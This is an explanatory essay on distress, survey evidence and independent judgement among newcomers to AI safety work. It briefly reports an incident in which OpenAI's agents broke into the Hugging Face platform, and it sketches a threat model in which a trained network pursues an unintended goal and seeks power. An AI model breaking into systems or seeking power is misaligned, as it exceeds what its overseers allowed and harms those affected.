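# Wellbeing and independent judgement among people entering AI safety

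## Who enters AI safety and what the work asks of them

AI safety is research, policy and support work that aims to prevent serious harm from advanced artificial intelligence, including the loss of human control over it. The field is small and has grown fast, and many of its members joined as students or recent graduates. People who enter it often report anxiety, guilt about resting and doubt that they are good enough. Some also feel pressure to adopt the field's established views or to settle every question alone before they start, and one person can feel both.

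People in AI safety worry most about existential risk, meaning human extinction or the permanent loss of humanity's prospects. They use the term "threat model" for a step-by-step account of how AI could cause a catastrophe. Neel Nanda gives a short one in *How I Formed My Own Views About AI Safety*, a 2022 essay about his first two years in the field. Developers train a neural network by adjusting it repeatedly until it scores well. The resulting network may pursue a goal other than the one they intended, and because power helps with nearly any goal, it may then have reason to seek power.

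How urgent this seems depends on a person's timelines, the field's word for an estimate of when AI will match or exceed people at most intellectual work. Timelines have shortened since 2022, when Nanda gave around thirty years as an example of a reasoned estimate. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity* reports that by late 2025 many people believed superintelligent AI would upend or destroy human life within ten years. The shift is due partly to the speed of recent progress and partly to the prospect of AI doing more of the work of building its successors. In late 2025, MATS, which trains safety researchers, interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders. Some teams at the leading AI companies reported that their way of working had completely changed in three years, and that they were moving towards AI agents that build whole software features by themselves. If that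 continues, each generation of AI could arrive faster than the last.

Nobody has a firm count of the people working on AI safety. In *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025*, McAleese (2025) estimated that there were about 1,100 full-time equivalents in September 2025, up from 400 in 2022, with 600 in technical research and 500 in policy, advocacy and similar work. McAleese listed organisations and estimated from their websites how many staff worked on safety. Commenters objected that this misses academics who work on the same problems under another label. The estimate also overcounts in places. It includes 25 people at one Cambridge centre, though a member of the centre thought that perhaps only a quarter of them belonged in the count, and it lists one technical organisation twice. BlueDot Impact, which runs courses for newcomers, refers to "a few thousand people". In *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk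 Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, the Bloomberg columnist Parmy Olson (2026) suggested a lower number, writing that everyone focused on making AI safe might fit on one transatlantic flight, though this relies on a rough estimate of staffing at the AI companies.

### Routes in, and where they lead

Many people first encounter AI safety in a student group, which often starts as a few people reading papers together. The AI Safety Seeding Initiative, which looks for students willing to found new groups, cites a 2023 survey of people working on catastrophic risks in which university groups were the most common influence on their careers. Only 37 of the top 100 American universities have an AI safety group. A founder has to speak in public, become "the AI safety person" on campus and trust their own knowledge enough to lead, usually alone. The initiative also reports that it is not uncommon for strong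 students to go from vague interest to a full-time job in six to twelve months, which is very quick compared with most professions.

Courses reach far more people. BlueDot Impact began in 2021 as reading groups at Cambridge, and according to its *About us* page, over 10,000 people have taken its free online classes in AI safety, AI governance and biosecurity. Each course takes 25 to 40 hours, so most of these people have had about a working week of instruction.

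Newcomers often go on to a fellowship, a paid training programme, usually lasting two to five months, in which they do a project under a mentor. The summer 2026 programme that MATS (2026) described to applicants ran for twelve weeks in Berkeley, London or remotely. Fellows agree on a project with their mentor in the early weeks, write a research plan, and present a poster at a symposium at the end. A research manager checks on them during the programme. They share an office, meals and housing, and about three quarters go on to a funded extension of six to twelve months, which requires their mentor's endorsement. For some months, a fellow's mentor, housemates, new friends and next reference may therefore all come from the same small field. MATS (2026) announced that the autumn programme pays $5,000 a month in addition to housing, meals and travel. MATS has supported over 500 researchers since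 late 2021 and reports that about 80% of its alumni now work in AI safety or security.

AI companies also run fellowships. In one project at Anthropic, fellows used a model with a preference for owls to generate sequences of numbers. They then trained a second model on the numbers and found that it had picked up the preference.

A PhD is a slower way into AI safety. The interpretability researcher Naomi Saphra told Transformer that safety is now a "super, super hot topic" among computer science students. But the average PhD stipend is roughly a fifth of the median technical salary at OpenAI, and many researchers feel they need to be inside a company to work on the most advanced models.

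Others enter mid-career, and the MATS interviews help explain why employers want them. Building a safety method into a company's products takes senior software engineering skills, which people typically develop over years in industry. Policy jobs require knowledge of how government works that people can't get from reading alone. These entrants have more to lose than students do, including a salary, a reputation and perhaps a partner's job in a particular city. BlueDot has awarded $12.6 million in grants to people changing careers or starting projects. Kairos (2026), which supports student groups and runs SPAR, a large research training programme, reports that many more people are now making what it calls "highly risky" moves, such as dropping out of university or leaving well-paid jobs to retrain quickly.

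Some people entering AI safety join AI companies, where they work alongside the people making the models more powerful. Non-profits such as Redwood Research and Apollo Research do related work, funded mostly by donors. Universities have research groups such as the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley. Governments also hire people in the field, and McAleese lists 75 at the UK's AI Security Institute and 50 at the European AI Office. Other people work independently on individual grants. Many jobs involve no research. Kairos argued in April 2026 that the field's biggest shortage had become generalists, the people who run programmes and organisations.

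### Effective altruism, the forums and the advice literature

Two overlapping communities built much of the AI safety field before universities took an interest. The rationalists, who set out to reason better, gathered around the forum LessWrong and the writings of Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in 2000. Many prominent researchers say his writings, including a very long Harry Potter fan fiction, drew them into the field. The other community is effective altruism, a movement that tries to find the most effective ways of doing good and act on them. It took up AI risk early and supplies much of the field's money. Its best-known funder, Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), has put more than $205 million into work on transformative AI since January 2024, according to the publication Transformer, which Coefficient Giving also funds. Until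 quite recently, most academics regarded AI safety as "very fringe", in the words of David Krueger, an AI professor in Montreal.

The field developed by publishing on its own forums, and it has partly stayed there because forums are fast. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, complained to Transformer that even the quickest conferences take about three months. Krueger once collected the reasons researchers outside universities gave for not publishing in the usual venues. They said they already worked with everyone they wanted to talk to, did not know how to write machine learning papers, and were too busy.

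Advice on coping and advice on thinking for oneself appeared in the same channels, but the advice on thinking for oneself is older. In 2008 a commenter on the blog Overcoming Bias regretted that there was no accepted term for a person's opinion before they take everybody else's into account. According to the EA Forum's *Independent impression*, Yudkowsky proposed that term in response, two LessWrong writers recommended in 2009 that people keep such impressions explicitly separate from their overall beliefs, and the idea then went largely unused until about 2017.

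Many in the community still recommend Nate Soares's earlier series *Replacing Guilt*, but the writing on distress has a clearer turning point in April 2022. Yudkowsky published a post that month, partly in jest, proposing that since humanity would probably not survive, people should aim to die with dignity. Dozens of readers argued about it, and several answered with their own ways of living with the prospect. Scammell and DivineMango (2022) gathered these into a reading list, *Mental Health and the Alignment Problem*, and expanded it a year later, after large advances in AI capabilities. The entries disagree. One writer holds that anyone who panics over a danger that a few minutes' action cannot change has lost touch with reality, while another finds the size of the problem thrilling. The compilers warn that what is great for one reader may be bad for another, and that none of it replaces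 professional help.

Since then, podcasts have added long interviews, notably those from the careers organisation 80,000 Hours. In nearly all of this material, one person describes what helped them cope. This is decent evidence of how people in the field feel, but weak evidence that a remedy works, because people who try one and feel no better rarely write about it.

### Some terms

An inside view, as Nanda uses the phrase, is a belief a person holds because they can follow the argument for it themselves. Someone who can lay out a threat model and defend each step has an inside view that AI is dangerous. Someone defers when they hold or act on a belief because people they trust hold it. Nanda, for instance, has not thought much about biosecurity and happily defers to Greg Lewis, a specialist.

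An all-things-considered view is what a person believes after weighing other people's opinions as well as their own reasoning. Suppose a student works through the arguments and estimates a 5% chance of an AI catastrophe, then learns that most researchers she respects say 20% or more, and settles on 12%. The 5% is her inside view, or independent impression, and the 12% is her all-things-considered view. Her inside view can change in response to the researchers' arguments, but not merely because they hold a different opinion.

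In practice, one's own impressions are hard to separate from other people's. The economist Robin Hanson asked in 2009 whether something he had looked up in an encyclopedia counted as his own impression or someone else's. Nanda describes a spectrum and notes that his own threat model still relies on other people for several steps, such as the assumption that human-level AI will come from deep learning.

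Forecasters use "inside view" differently, to mean a prediction from the details of the case, while an "outside view" is a prediction from how similar cases turned out. EA Forum's *Inside vs. outside view* borrows an example from the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Dan Lovallo. One can estimate how long a team will need to write a curriculum by studying the team and its plan (the inside view) or by looking up how long earlier teams took (the outside view). Forecasters generally trust the outside view more, which probably confuses newcomers who have just been told to form an inside view. In Center on Long-Term Risk's *Taboo "Outside View"* (2021), Daniel Kokotajlo listed the ways people around him used the two phrases. Trusting a chosen few experts had come to count as an "inside view", and one well-known timelines model appeared on both lists. He wanted people to drop the terms, but they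 are still in use. The interviewer for *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024), a set of conversations with people in the field, asked participants for their inside view, meaning roughly what Nanda means by it.

Terms for distress also need careful use. A researcher who sleeps badly before a deadline and recovers over the weekend is under ordinary strain. Burnout is exhaustion, detachment and reduced effectiveness after prolonged work stress. The same researcher would show all three if, months later, they came back from a holiday still tired, no longer cared how the project turned out and needed a day for what used to take an hour. The World Health Organization classes burnout as an occupational phenomenon, not a medical condition.

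A clinical disorder is a condition that a professional diagnoses against set criteria, and it usually affects much more than a person's work. For generalised anxiety disorder, the standard American manual requires excessive, hard-to-control worry on most days for at least six months, with further symptoms such as restlessness or poor sleep, and real distress or impairment. A holiday can relieve strain, but it will not treat depression. One person can have both burnout and a disorder, but a high rate of burnout in a survey does not establish that disorders are common.

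### What is unusual about the work

Like many jobs, AI safety work can wear people out. Many who do it also believe that everyone's lives are at stake, including their own family's, and that the outcome may be settled within a few years.

They also get little feedback. A safety researcher may never learn whether a paper lowered the risk, and Nanda doubts that some of his own early research was useful. Training programmes also lack good evidence of their effect. *Do AI safety talent programmes work?* covers 17 of them and finds that none has measured its effect against a comparison group, although every one turns away enough applicants to form one.

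For most of the field's history, the public did not care about AI safety. Nanda wrote in 2022 that the vast majority of the world thought it was nonsense. That has begun to change. Applications to SPAR rose from 2,400 to 6,000 in six months of 2026, and Kairos reports that many applicants mention recent events, such as Anthropic's Claude Mythos model or the incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into the model-sharing platform Hugging Face. But applicants are not representative of the public, and a newcomer's parents may still find the career change baffling.

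Newcomers cannot look up the answers to the field's basic questions. Capable researchers disagree about how likely catastrophe is, how it would happen and which research would help. Nanda observes that they cannot all be right. He would fund nearly every safety researcher who has their own agenda, including those whose agendas he thinks are worthless.

People entering AI safety are often at the start of their working lives. Employers told MATS that talented juniors were arriving faster than organisations could absorb them, and that senior researchers who could supervise them were scarcest. Someone in a first job who is still learning how hard they can work and whose judgement to trust may have few experienced colleagues with time to discuss these questions.

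## How common the distress is

Nobody seems to have asked a representative sample of AI safety workers about their mental health. The nearest substitute is a 2026 survey by Clearer Thinking, a self-improvement organisation that Spencer Greenberg founded and runs. The team posted an open invitation on the EA Forum to anyone who was working or had worked on a high-impact problem. Its examples included AI safety, climate change, animal welfare, global health and nuclear safety. Readers knew before they clicked that the survey was about psychological challenges.

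Greenberg told 80,000 Hours that 60 to 110 people answered each question, because some questions were optional and some people gave up partway. Most respondents were between about 25 and 45 and had worked in their field for less than ten years. The most common problem was difficulty switching off after work (68%), followed by impostor feelings (60%), burnout (59%), guilt (56%) and anxiety or worry (54%). Impostor feelings are a persistent fear of not deserving one's place despite evidence of competence. *Spencer Greenberg on staying sane while trying to save the world* (Rodriguez, 2026), a summary of the same interview, adds that 32% felt lonely or isolated, 29% felt hopeless or depressed, 28% had trouble getting on with other people, and 22% were afraid of dying.

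The median respondent ticked six problems. That number depends partly on how long the list was, so the answers about consequences are more informative. Just over half (52%) said the problems did at least moderate harm to their effectiveness, and 45% had considered cutting back or leaving because of them.

Very few, however, seemed to have generalised anxiety disorder or major depression. Rodriguez, the interviewer, found it odd that people who had thought of quitting were not anxious or depressed. Greenberg replied that the two disorders are particular patterns of symptoms, and that people can struggle a lot without fitting either. This is believable, though a questionnaire cannot diagnose anyone, and a person whose medication is working may score as healthy.

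### What eighty answers can show

Suppose first that the respondents, about 80 on a typical question, were a random sample of everyone doing this kind of work. The standard error of a percentage is the square root of p(1 − p)/n, where p is the share who said yes and n is the number who answered. For 68% of 80 people, that is 5.2 points. The 95% margin is about twice the standard error, so the true figure could be anywhere from 58% to 78%. The margin is 12 points with 60 answers and 9 points with 110.

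The order of the list therefore means little. One person separates impostor feelings from burnout, and about five separate impostor feelings from anxiety.

The bigger problem is that the respondents were not a random sample. People who are struggling have more reason to answer a survey about struggling. If people who cannot switch off were twice as likely to answer as people who can, a true rate of 52% would show up as 68%. If they were three times as likely, a true rate of 42% would give the same result. Collecting more answers in the same way would not reduce this bias.

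Some of the bias may also lower the published rates. Clearer Thinking wanted to hear from former workers, but someone who burned out and left two years ago probably no longer reads the EA Forum. The true rates are still probably lower than the published ones, but they are unlikely to be low. For a true rate of 20% to appear as 68%, people with the problem would have to be more than eight times as likely to answer as people without it, which seems unlikely for a survey that takes five minutes.

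Rodriguez's summary also combines people working on different causes and gives no separate figures for AI safety, so people who work on factory farming or global health may heavily influence the percentages. *2/3 Aussie and NZ AI Safety folk often or sometimes feel lonely or disconnected* reports a 2024 survey that covered only AI safety. Of the 37 respondents in Australia and New Zealand, 20 hoped to enter the field and 17 already worked in it, which makes this the closest thing to a survey of newcomers. Its author, who runs an organisation that supports the field there, first interviewed 35 people for about an hour each and then based the questions on the problems they raised.

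Of the 36 respondents who answered the question on loneliness, 14 (39%) had felt lonely or disconnected often or always while pursuing an AI safety career, and another 12 sometimes had. About 83% had felt low confidence, self-doubt or fear of failure at least sometimes, as would probably most people starting out in any demanding career. The loneliness may also have a local cause. Respondents rated the lack of well-paid jobs nearby as their biggest obstacle, and a person in Perth who wants to work on AI safety may have hardly any peers in the city. In Berkeley, the problem could instead be that they are surrounded by people in the field.

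### Surveys of the wider movement

Effective altruists, who make up a good part of the field, have surveyed one another's mental health several times. The results look contradictory because the surveys asked different questions.

In a 2019 survey of 303 effective altruists, 45% reported a formal diagnosis of at least one mental disorder, and 71% either had a diagnosis or suspected they should have one. The analyst compared this with national rates, which did not exceed about 25% in any country where the movement had a presence, and concluded that there was certainly some selection. Either the movement or the survey attracted people with disorders, but the data could not show which. The rates were also not directly comparable, because respondents listed any diagnosis they had ever received, whereas national rates count people who are ill in a given year. A similar difference probably explains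 much of the gap between the 45% and Greenberg's "very few", since his questionnaires covered current symptoms.

The 2019 analyst also ran 20 regressions to test whether people more involved in effective altruism had worse mental health. In 17 of them, the more involved people had slightly better mental health, and none of the 20 results was statistically significant. This is weak evidence, but it does not support the common suspicion that effective altruism makes people ill.

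A 2021 follow-up gathered 352 responses. Its purpose was to learn more about people who were already struggling, so it cannot show how common struggling is.

The movement's general survey of 2022 is the best guide to the whole membership, because people took it for many reasons other than an interest in mental health. Its only question on the subject was whether respondents' experiences with effective altruism had made their mental health better or worse. In response, 36.8% said better, 36.0% reported no change, and 16.4% said worse, including 2.8% who said much worse. More engaged members were more likely to report a change in either direction. The 16.4% figure is probably too low, because people the movement had badly hurt may have left before the survey.

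These answers are compatible with Clearer Thinking's. The 2022 question measured how people thought the movement had changed their mental health, while Clearer Thinking asked what people found hard about the work. A student who found friends and a purpose through the movement can truthfully say that it improved her mental health and still be unable to stop thinking about work at night.

Jennings, Grossmann and Farkas (2023), in *2023 EA Mental Health and Productivity Survey Results*, asked about distress and work. Their percentages imply about 187 respondents, whose average age was 29. Respondents struggled most with concentration (55%), productivity (36%) and procrastination (34%). More than a quarter had, or suspected they should have, a diagnosis for each of depression, anxiety disorders and ADHD. Yet 58% called their mental health good or better. Average life satisfaction was 6.6 out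 of 10, compared with 7.3 across the European Union in 2018.

Jennings and colleagues warn against treating any of these results as rates for the whole community. They had advertised heavily in groups interested in mental health, and a commenter who compared the sample with the general survey found that it over-represented women and highly engaged members. The low life satisfaction could be due entirely to who answered the survey.

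In early 2026 Rethink Wellbeing, a non-profit that runs mental health programmes for effective altruists and had helped with the 2023 survey, launched another survey. Its questionnaire, *EA Mental Health & Productivity Survey 2026*, was open to any adult who engaged with the movement's ideas in any way, "whether you're thriving, struggling, or somewhere in between". That wording should attract a broader group than an invitation to discuss psychological challenges. In its appeal for answers, *How Are EAs Really Doing?*, the organisation set a deadline of 15 March and promised results in April or May, but it does not appear to have published them.

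### How much work the distress costs

In August 2026 a writer on the EA Forum discussed Clearer Thinking's results and asked Anthropic's model Fable 5 how much work the AI safety field was losing to mental health problems. The model's rough estimate was 6 to 7% of total output, with an 80% chance that the true figure was between about 3% and 13%. The writer skimmed the calculation and thought it fairly reasonable, but suspected that the real loss was larger. McAleese estimates that the field has 1,100 full-time workers, so a loss of 6 to 7% would equal the work of about 70 people.

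The 2019 survey provides a rough check because its 303 respondents reported actual hours. In the previous two weeks they had worked 16,737 hours, missed 1,758 because of mental illness and missed 1,899 for other reasons such as holidays. Mental illness therefore accounted for 8.6% of the 20,394 total hours, or 9.5% if the other absences are excluded.

The two estimates are close, but the 2019 figure includes only hours away from work, while the other is an estimate of lost output. Lost output should also include time people spend at their desks too anxious to work, so that estimate should be higher than the 2019 figure, but it is lower. Perhaps the 2019 respondents were less healthy than the field as a whole. Some had lost their jobs because of illness and counted full weeks of missed work, which raised the average.

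The loss looks far bigger when the question is looser. Respondents in 2023 planned an average of 41 productive hours a week and managed 29. They attributed 10.5 lost hours, about a quarter of the planned week, to internal reasons such as their mental wellbeing. But "internal reasons" includes ordinary procrastination. Also, 72% of people reported ten lost hours or fewer, so a minority with very high numbers must have raised the average.

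*Effective Peer Support for Effective Altruism (EA)*, a proposal for a support programme, bases its estimate on the number of people affected. It assumes that each of them loses 35% of their productivity, and gives a total loss of 5 to 10%, equal to losing about 400 of the movement's 7,400 most engaged members. These figures imply that between 14% and 29% of members are affected, which is a reasonable range but still an assumption.

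Rethink Wellbeing also uses 35%, as an upper limit, and adds that 74% of effective altruists with poor mental health have unmet needs. The 74% may come from the 2023 survey, in which 26% of respondents said they were getting the support they wanted. If so, the claim is too strong, because the respondents included people in good health, and most of the other 74% answered "partly", some because they did not need much support. Organisations that want funding for mental health programmes have a reason to prefer the larger numbers.

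All these estimates also compare a distressed person with an imagined one who is calm and works just as hard. A commenter on the August post questioned that comparison. People change careers and work long hours because they believe the stakes are enormous, and the same belief makes them anxious. If both effects have one cause, removing all the anxiety might remove some of the effort too. A loss of 5 to 10% is a fair guess, but nobody has shown that the field could recover that much.

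### A special burden, or what academics report too

The liveliest argument under the August post was about what causes the distress. The post's author had described the stress of trying to stop a disaster that the rest of the world seems determined to bring about. Kelly Bene, who does not work in the field, suspected more ordinary causes: long hours, poor boundaries, competition for status, and people willing to sacrifice the rest of their lives to succeed. Bene was suspicious of blaming the distress on the importance of the work because that explanation flatters the people who do it. If the causes are mostly ordinary, the field can use remedies that others have already studied.

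To support this, Kelly Bene posted figures on early-career academics that a chatbot had collected. Most of them look much like Clearer Thinking's.

| Problem | Clearer Thinking | Academics | Who the academic figure counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difficulty switching off | 68% | 78% | PhD students who put work–life balance among their top five concerns |
| | | 49% | PhD students who saw a long-hours culture at their university |
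| Impostor feelings | 60% | 42% | Australian PhD students with frequent impostor thoughts |
| | | 26% | Australian PhD students with serious or intense ones |
| Anxiety | 54% | 39% | Postdocs with symptoms of an anxiety disorder |
| | | 17% | PhD students with clinically significant symptoms |
| Hopelessness or depression | 29% | 27% | Postdocs with symptoms of a depressive disorder |
| | | 24% | PhD students with clinically significant symptoms |
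| Loneliness | 32% | 24% | Berlin doctoral researchers who were severely lonely during the pandemic |
| Thoughts of leaving | 45% | 51% | Postdocs who had considered leaving over work-related mental health |

Hardly any of these rows compare like with like, and the figures on switching off are the worst match. The 78% and 49% come from a 2019 survey of 6,320 PhD students by the journal Nature. Students who ranked work–life balance among their top five concerns showed only that it concerned them more than most other items on a list, not how bad it was. A later Nature survey, which used different wording, found that 41% of graduate students were very concerned about work–life balance, compared with the earlier 78%. Nearly half of the students in the later survey also agreed that there was "a long-hours culture at my university", but students who don't work long hours themselves could agree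 with that.

Kelly Bene reports that, in a study of 302 students, 42% had frequent impostor thoughts and 26% had serious or intense ones, but doesn't make clear whether the second group is part of the first. The total is 68% if the groups are separate and 42% if they aren't, so the academic rate could be higher or lower than Clearer Thinking's 60%. Clearer Thinking's respondents only had to tick "imposter syndrome" on a list.

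The table's anxiety figures, 54% for existential risk and 17% for academia, are not directly comparable. The 54% are people who ticked "anxiety or worry", while the 17% comes from a meta-analysis of nine studies with 15,626 PhD students and includes only those with clinically significant symptoms. Greenberg's team also used questionnaires for anxiety disorder and depression, and very few respondents qualified for either. On this measure, the closest to the academic one, people working on existential risk and other large problems may be doing better than PhD students. That would be evidence against the view that the subject matter is uniquely damaging, but it is weak evidence because the sample is small and self-selected.

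The two surveys are most comparable on thoughts of leaving. Both asked whether people had considered leaving because of their mental health or the psychological strain of the work. Postdocs were slightly more likely to say yes, even though Clearer Thinking also counted people who had only thought of cutting back, but the difference is well within the margin of error.

Surveys of ambitious young people in competitive careers routinely find high percentages, so high percentages alone don't show that AI safety is unusual. The comparison still doesn't establish that the two groups are equally distressed.

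Clinical experience supports the other side. In *6 non-obvious mental health issues specific to AI safety*, the psychotherapist Igor Ivanov reports patterns among clients in the field that he considers highly specific to the group, and he attributes them to AI safety being an unusual field. A therapist hears far more detail than a checklist can collect. But Ivanov sees only people who seek help, and what a person worries about may not be why they worry. A safety researcher who lies awake over a new model might have been just as anxious in any other profession.

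Clearer Thinking's list is weak evidence for the ordinary explanation. Fear of death and hopelessness, the problems one would most expect from believing that humanity may soon die, were among the least common. The most common problems were those of overworked professionals in any field. For some people, the special burden of AI safety may well be the cause of these problems too, because the stakes make it hard to stop working or to rest without guilt. The list doesn't show whether people are overworked for this reason or for an ordinary one, such as a demanding boss.

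Another commenter argued that academia is notorious for bad pay, too many PhDs and insecure jobs, but AI safety has plenty of money and still produces similar distress, so something else must be causing it, presumably the risk itself. Kelly Bene replied that many newcomers to AI safety also lack secure jobs, since they often move from one short fellowship or grant to the next. This makes the commenter's argument much weaker. Bene did not claim that existential risk contributes little, and job insecurity and existential risk could both distress the same person.

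Separating them would take a survey with better questions and a better sample. Researchers would recruit from staff lists and fellowship cohorts instead of through an open call, and present the survey as a general one about working life, so that people in distress had no special reason to answer. They would give the same established questionnaires for burnout, anxiety, depression and impostor feelings to people in AI safety and to comparison groups of similar age, income, hours and contract length. One comparison group would be machine learning students and engineers who do not work on safety. Another would be people in global health or animal welfare organisations within effective altruism, who share much of the culture but do not spend their days thinking about human extinction.

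If worry about existential risk causes the distress, a researcher who expects catastrophe within five years should be more distressed than a colleague with the same contract and hours who thinks it unlikely. If working conditions are the cause, these beliefs should matter little, and distress should rise as contracts near their end. Even a clear link between beliefs and distress would not prove that the beliefs cause it, because anxious people may be quicker to accept frightening forecasts.

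For that reason, researchers would need to measure people before they enter the field and follow them afterwards. Rejected fellowship applicants would make a natural comparison group, since they share the fellows' concern about AI but don't have the job. If they became just as distressed as the fellows, the job would be an unlikely cause, though researchers would have to allow for distress caused by the rejection itself.

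The main obstacle is that the field is small. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between 60% in one group and 50% in another, a survey needs about 385 people in each. By McAleese's count, 385 people is more than a third of everyone working full-time on AI safety. With 80 in each group, a survey could reliably detect only gaps of about 22 percentage points or more.

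## Fear of catastrophe and constant monitoring of the news

In November 2026 Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI models from human feedback, said at the Hinton Lectures in Toronto that he saw a high risk of AI taking over within the next three years, according to Forbes Australia. Two months earlier, the Center for AI Safety's newsletter reported that Evan Hubinger had personally estimated the risk of human extinction within a decade at above 10%. Hubinger, who leads research at Anthropic on alignment (getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend), considered current models low-risk.

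A newcomer can't easily dismiss either of them as ill-informed. In Clearer Thinking's survey, 54% of respondents reported anxiety or worry, and people in AI safety keep coming across new reasons to worry. How long the fear lasts depends partly on what they do next, and many look for more news.

### How checking becomes a habit

Suppose a fellow reads Christiano's remark on her phone at eleven at night. Her body reacts as it would to a danger in the room. Greenberg told 80,000 Hours that this state prepares a person for drastic action, which is useful in a fire. But nothing she can do that night will change the risk of an AI takeover, so she looks for more information instead. She opens X to see what other researchers think and finds one who considers Christiano too pessimistic. She feels better for ten minutes. Then she reads a reply that disputes this, or wonders what else she has missed,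 and looks again. Because checking brought some relief, she will probably check sooner the next time she is frightened.

Therapists who treat people working on existential risk told Rodriguez that some clients live in a chronic, low-grade state of emergency, compulsively monitoring news sites and feeling unable to slow down. Rodriguez suggested to Greenberg that watching a danger approach may feel safer than letting it creep up. Other people open social media to escape a hard piece of work and end up with a second worry. Greenberg guessed that at least 97% of the time, someone who checks the news is reminded of an old danger rather than learning of a new one. He offered no data for the number, but most people in AI safety already expect fast progress, so they may not learn much from a post about another impressive model.

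*Doomscrolling, mental health, and psychological well-being in adolescents and adults*, a review of research on the habit, defines doomscrolling as repeatedly engaging with distressing material online and finding it hard to stop even though it feels unpleasant. Reading a lot of bad news is not in itself the problem. A policy researcher may read about AI risk all day for her job, but she is not doomscrolling if she can stop when work ends and think about something else.

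### The nervous flyer

Greenberg has a friend who is still extremely afraid of flying even though he flies regularly, and facing a fear repeatedly usually weakens it. Before each trip, he constantly checks the weather reports. He flies if the forecast is perfect, and if it is doubtful he cancels or travels some other way. So he learns from each safe landing only that flying is safe if he watches the weather obsessively and avoids flying in bad weather, which gives him another reason to check next time.

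Clinical psychologists call such precautions safety behaviours. A person uses them, openly or in their head, to prevent something they fear or to limit the damage. People with social anxiety generally come across better than they think, so other people's friendly reactions should gradually reassure them. According to one explanation in *Sub-types of safety behaviours and their effects on social anxiety disorder*, this doesn't happen because they credit the reactions to a precaution, such as rehearsing each sentence before speaking.

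Asking for reassurance can have the same effect. According to *The role of reassurance seeking in obsessive compulsive disorder*, reassurance lowers anxiety for a while, partly because the person giving it takes on some of the responsibility. Over time, it stops the anxious person from finding out that the feared event would not have happened even without reassurance. Researchers have also linked checking, reassurance seeking and over-planning to generalised anxiety. *Self-help guided by trained lay providers for generalized anxiety disorder* is the plan for a trial that would treat these habits in older adults with exercises that expose them to uncertainty.

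Deliberate exposure works by removing the precaution. Greenberg's friend would fly repeatedly without checking the forecast, leaving that to the pilots. He would be frightened at first, but after several ordinary landings he could credit his safety only to the aeroplane, not to his checking. Someone who reads every alarming story about AI may believe this is hardening them, but reading is the precaution they take whenever they feel afraid, so they get little of the benefit of exposure.

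Rodriguez raised the analogy's obvious weakness, which is that flying is safe and advanced AI may not be. She answered that following every update does not make anyone safer. Exposure cannot show a fellow that AI is harmless, but it may correct her beliefs about checking the news, which can be wrong even if her beliefs about AI are right. If she stays off X for a weekend, she may find that she missed nothing she needed and that she could bear not knowing until Monday.

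Ruby, a writer on LessWrong, takes a similar view in *A Slow Guide to Confronting Doom* (2025). For people who can think of nothing else, Ruby recommends exposure and response prevention, a treatment in which a person faces whatever sets off the fear and then refrains from the usual ritual. Here the person faces both the painful feelings and the things that provoke them. For example, someone might read a whole grim forecast, then leave their phone in another room for the evening. Nobody seems to have run a trial of this treatment for fear of AI.

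The pandemic is a closer comparison than flying, because the danger was real and the information changed daily. *The Impact of COVID-19 Related Social Distancing on Mental Health Outcomes* notes that health authorities recommended hand washing but not constant news checking. Checking gave people a temporary sense of control. The review cites a study of American undergraduates in which Knowles and colleagues found that anxiety about the virus correlated strongly with a group of safety behaviours that included checking the news.

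A correlation can't show whether checking made the students anxious or anxious students checked more. Research on doomscrolling has the same problem. *'I cannot see ahead'*, a study of adults who had survived severe earthquakes in Türkiye, found that more distressed people doomscrolled more, and it cites pandemic research in which doomscrolling predicted distress. Both findings would be expected if distress and doomscrolling increased each other, but also if an anxious temperament led to both. *Impact of Media-Induced Uncertainty on Mental Health* favours the first explanation and adds that avoiding the news can improve wellbeing. Decades of work on anxiety disorders support the clinical account of checking, but its extension to news about AI, though plausible, is much less well supported.

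### When the belief survives inspection

Cognitive behavioural therapy (CBT) treats distress by changing habits of thought and action. One standard exercise is to weigh the evidence for a frightening belief. Suppose a friend has not replied to a message and you conclude that he no longer likes you. You list the evidence on each side, remember that he is always slow to reply and that he invited you to dinner last week, and feel better.

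Greenberg considers this exercise unhelpful for fears about existential risk. People who work on it have usually already thought hard about the evidence and found it alarming. A fellow who makes the list will put Christiano and Hubinger near the top of the first column. If her therapist keeps treating the fear as a thinking error, she may decide that the therapist does not understand the subject, and she could well be right.

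The exercise may still help with narrower beliefs. Late at night, a fellow can easily combine the two warnings into "experts say we will all be dead in three years", which neither man said. Christiano was talking about a takeover. Hubinger was estimating the risk of extinction over a decade, and his estimate is compatible with a nearly 90% chance that humanity survives that decade. A 10% risk spread evenly over ten years is about 1% a year. The fellow can also ask what evidence she has that she must read every new post on the day it appears.

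Comparisons with familiar risks help some people. An essay quoted by Scammell and DivineMango compares a 2% chance of an AI apocalypse with the lifetime odds of dying in a car crash (about 1%) or of cancer (about 14%). Most people live with those odds without thinking about them every hour. Hubinger's estimate is closer to the odds for cancer, but cancer is unlikely to kill a 25-year-old within ten years, and it does not kill everyone she knows at the same time. Scammell and DivineMango point out that the essay's main argument, that AI should not change most people's life plans much, seems to hold only if the risk is below about 40%. It offers little to someone who believes catastrophe is more likely than not.

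### Accepting the danger and still fighting it

If the danger may be real, the aim can't be to argue the fear away completely. Greenberg suggests acceptance, meaning that a person stops mentally rebelling against the possibility of catastrophe but still works as hard as ever to prevent it. He compares such a person to a patient who will probably die within a year but can improve the odds with treatment. A patient who accepts that death is likely can still attend every appointment, while one in denial may skip treatment and still keep thinking about death.

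He also compares two people who each have $7,000 in the bank. The one who had $10,000 and lost $3,000 to a scam feels sick, while the one who had $4,000 and received $3,000 is delighted. In his view, acceptance means letting the baseline people compare their situation with move to match the facts, which they often resist after bad news. A person who still half expects the ordinary future they imagined at eighteen will feel the loss again with each new forecast.

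Ruby, by contrast, refuses to accept the situation and wants to change it, but accepts the feelings it causes, reasoning that a person can tolerate almost any emotion and can feel several at once. Someone can be sad about the future and still enjoy a meal. This borrows from acceptance and commitment therapy, which teaches people to make room for painful feelings while acting on their values. In a companion essay, *A collection of approaches to confronting doom, and my thoughts on them*, Ruby notes that someone who accepts a feeling in order to get rid of it is technically still fighting it, but that this sometimes works anyway.

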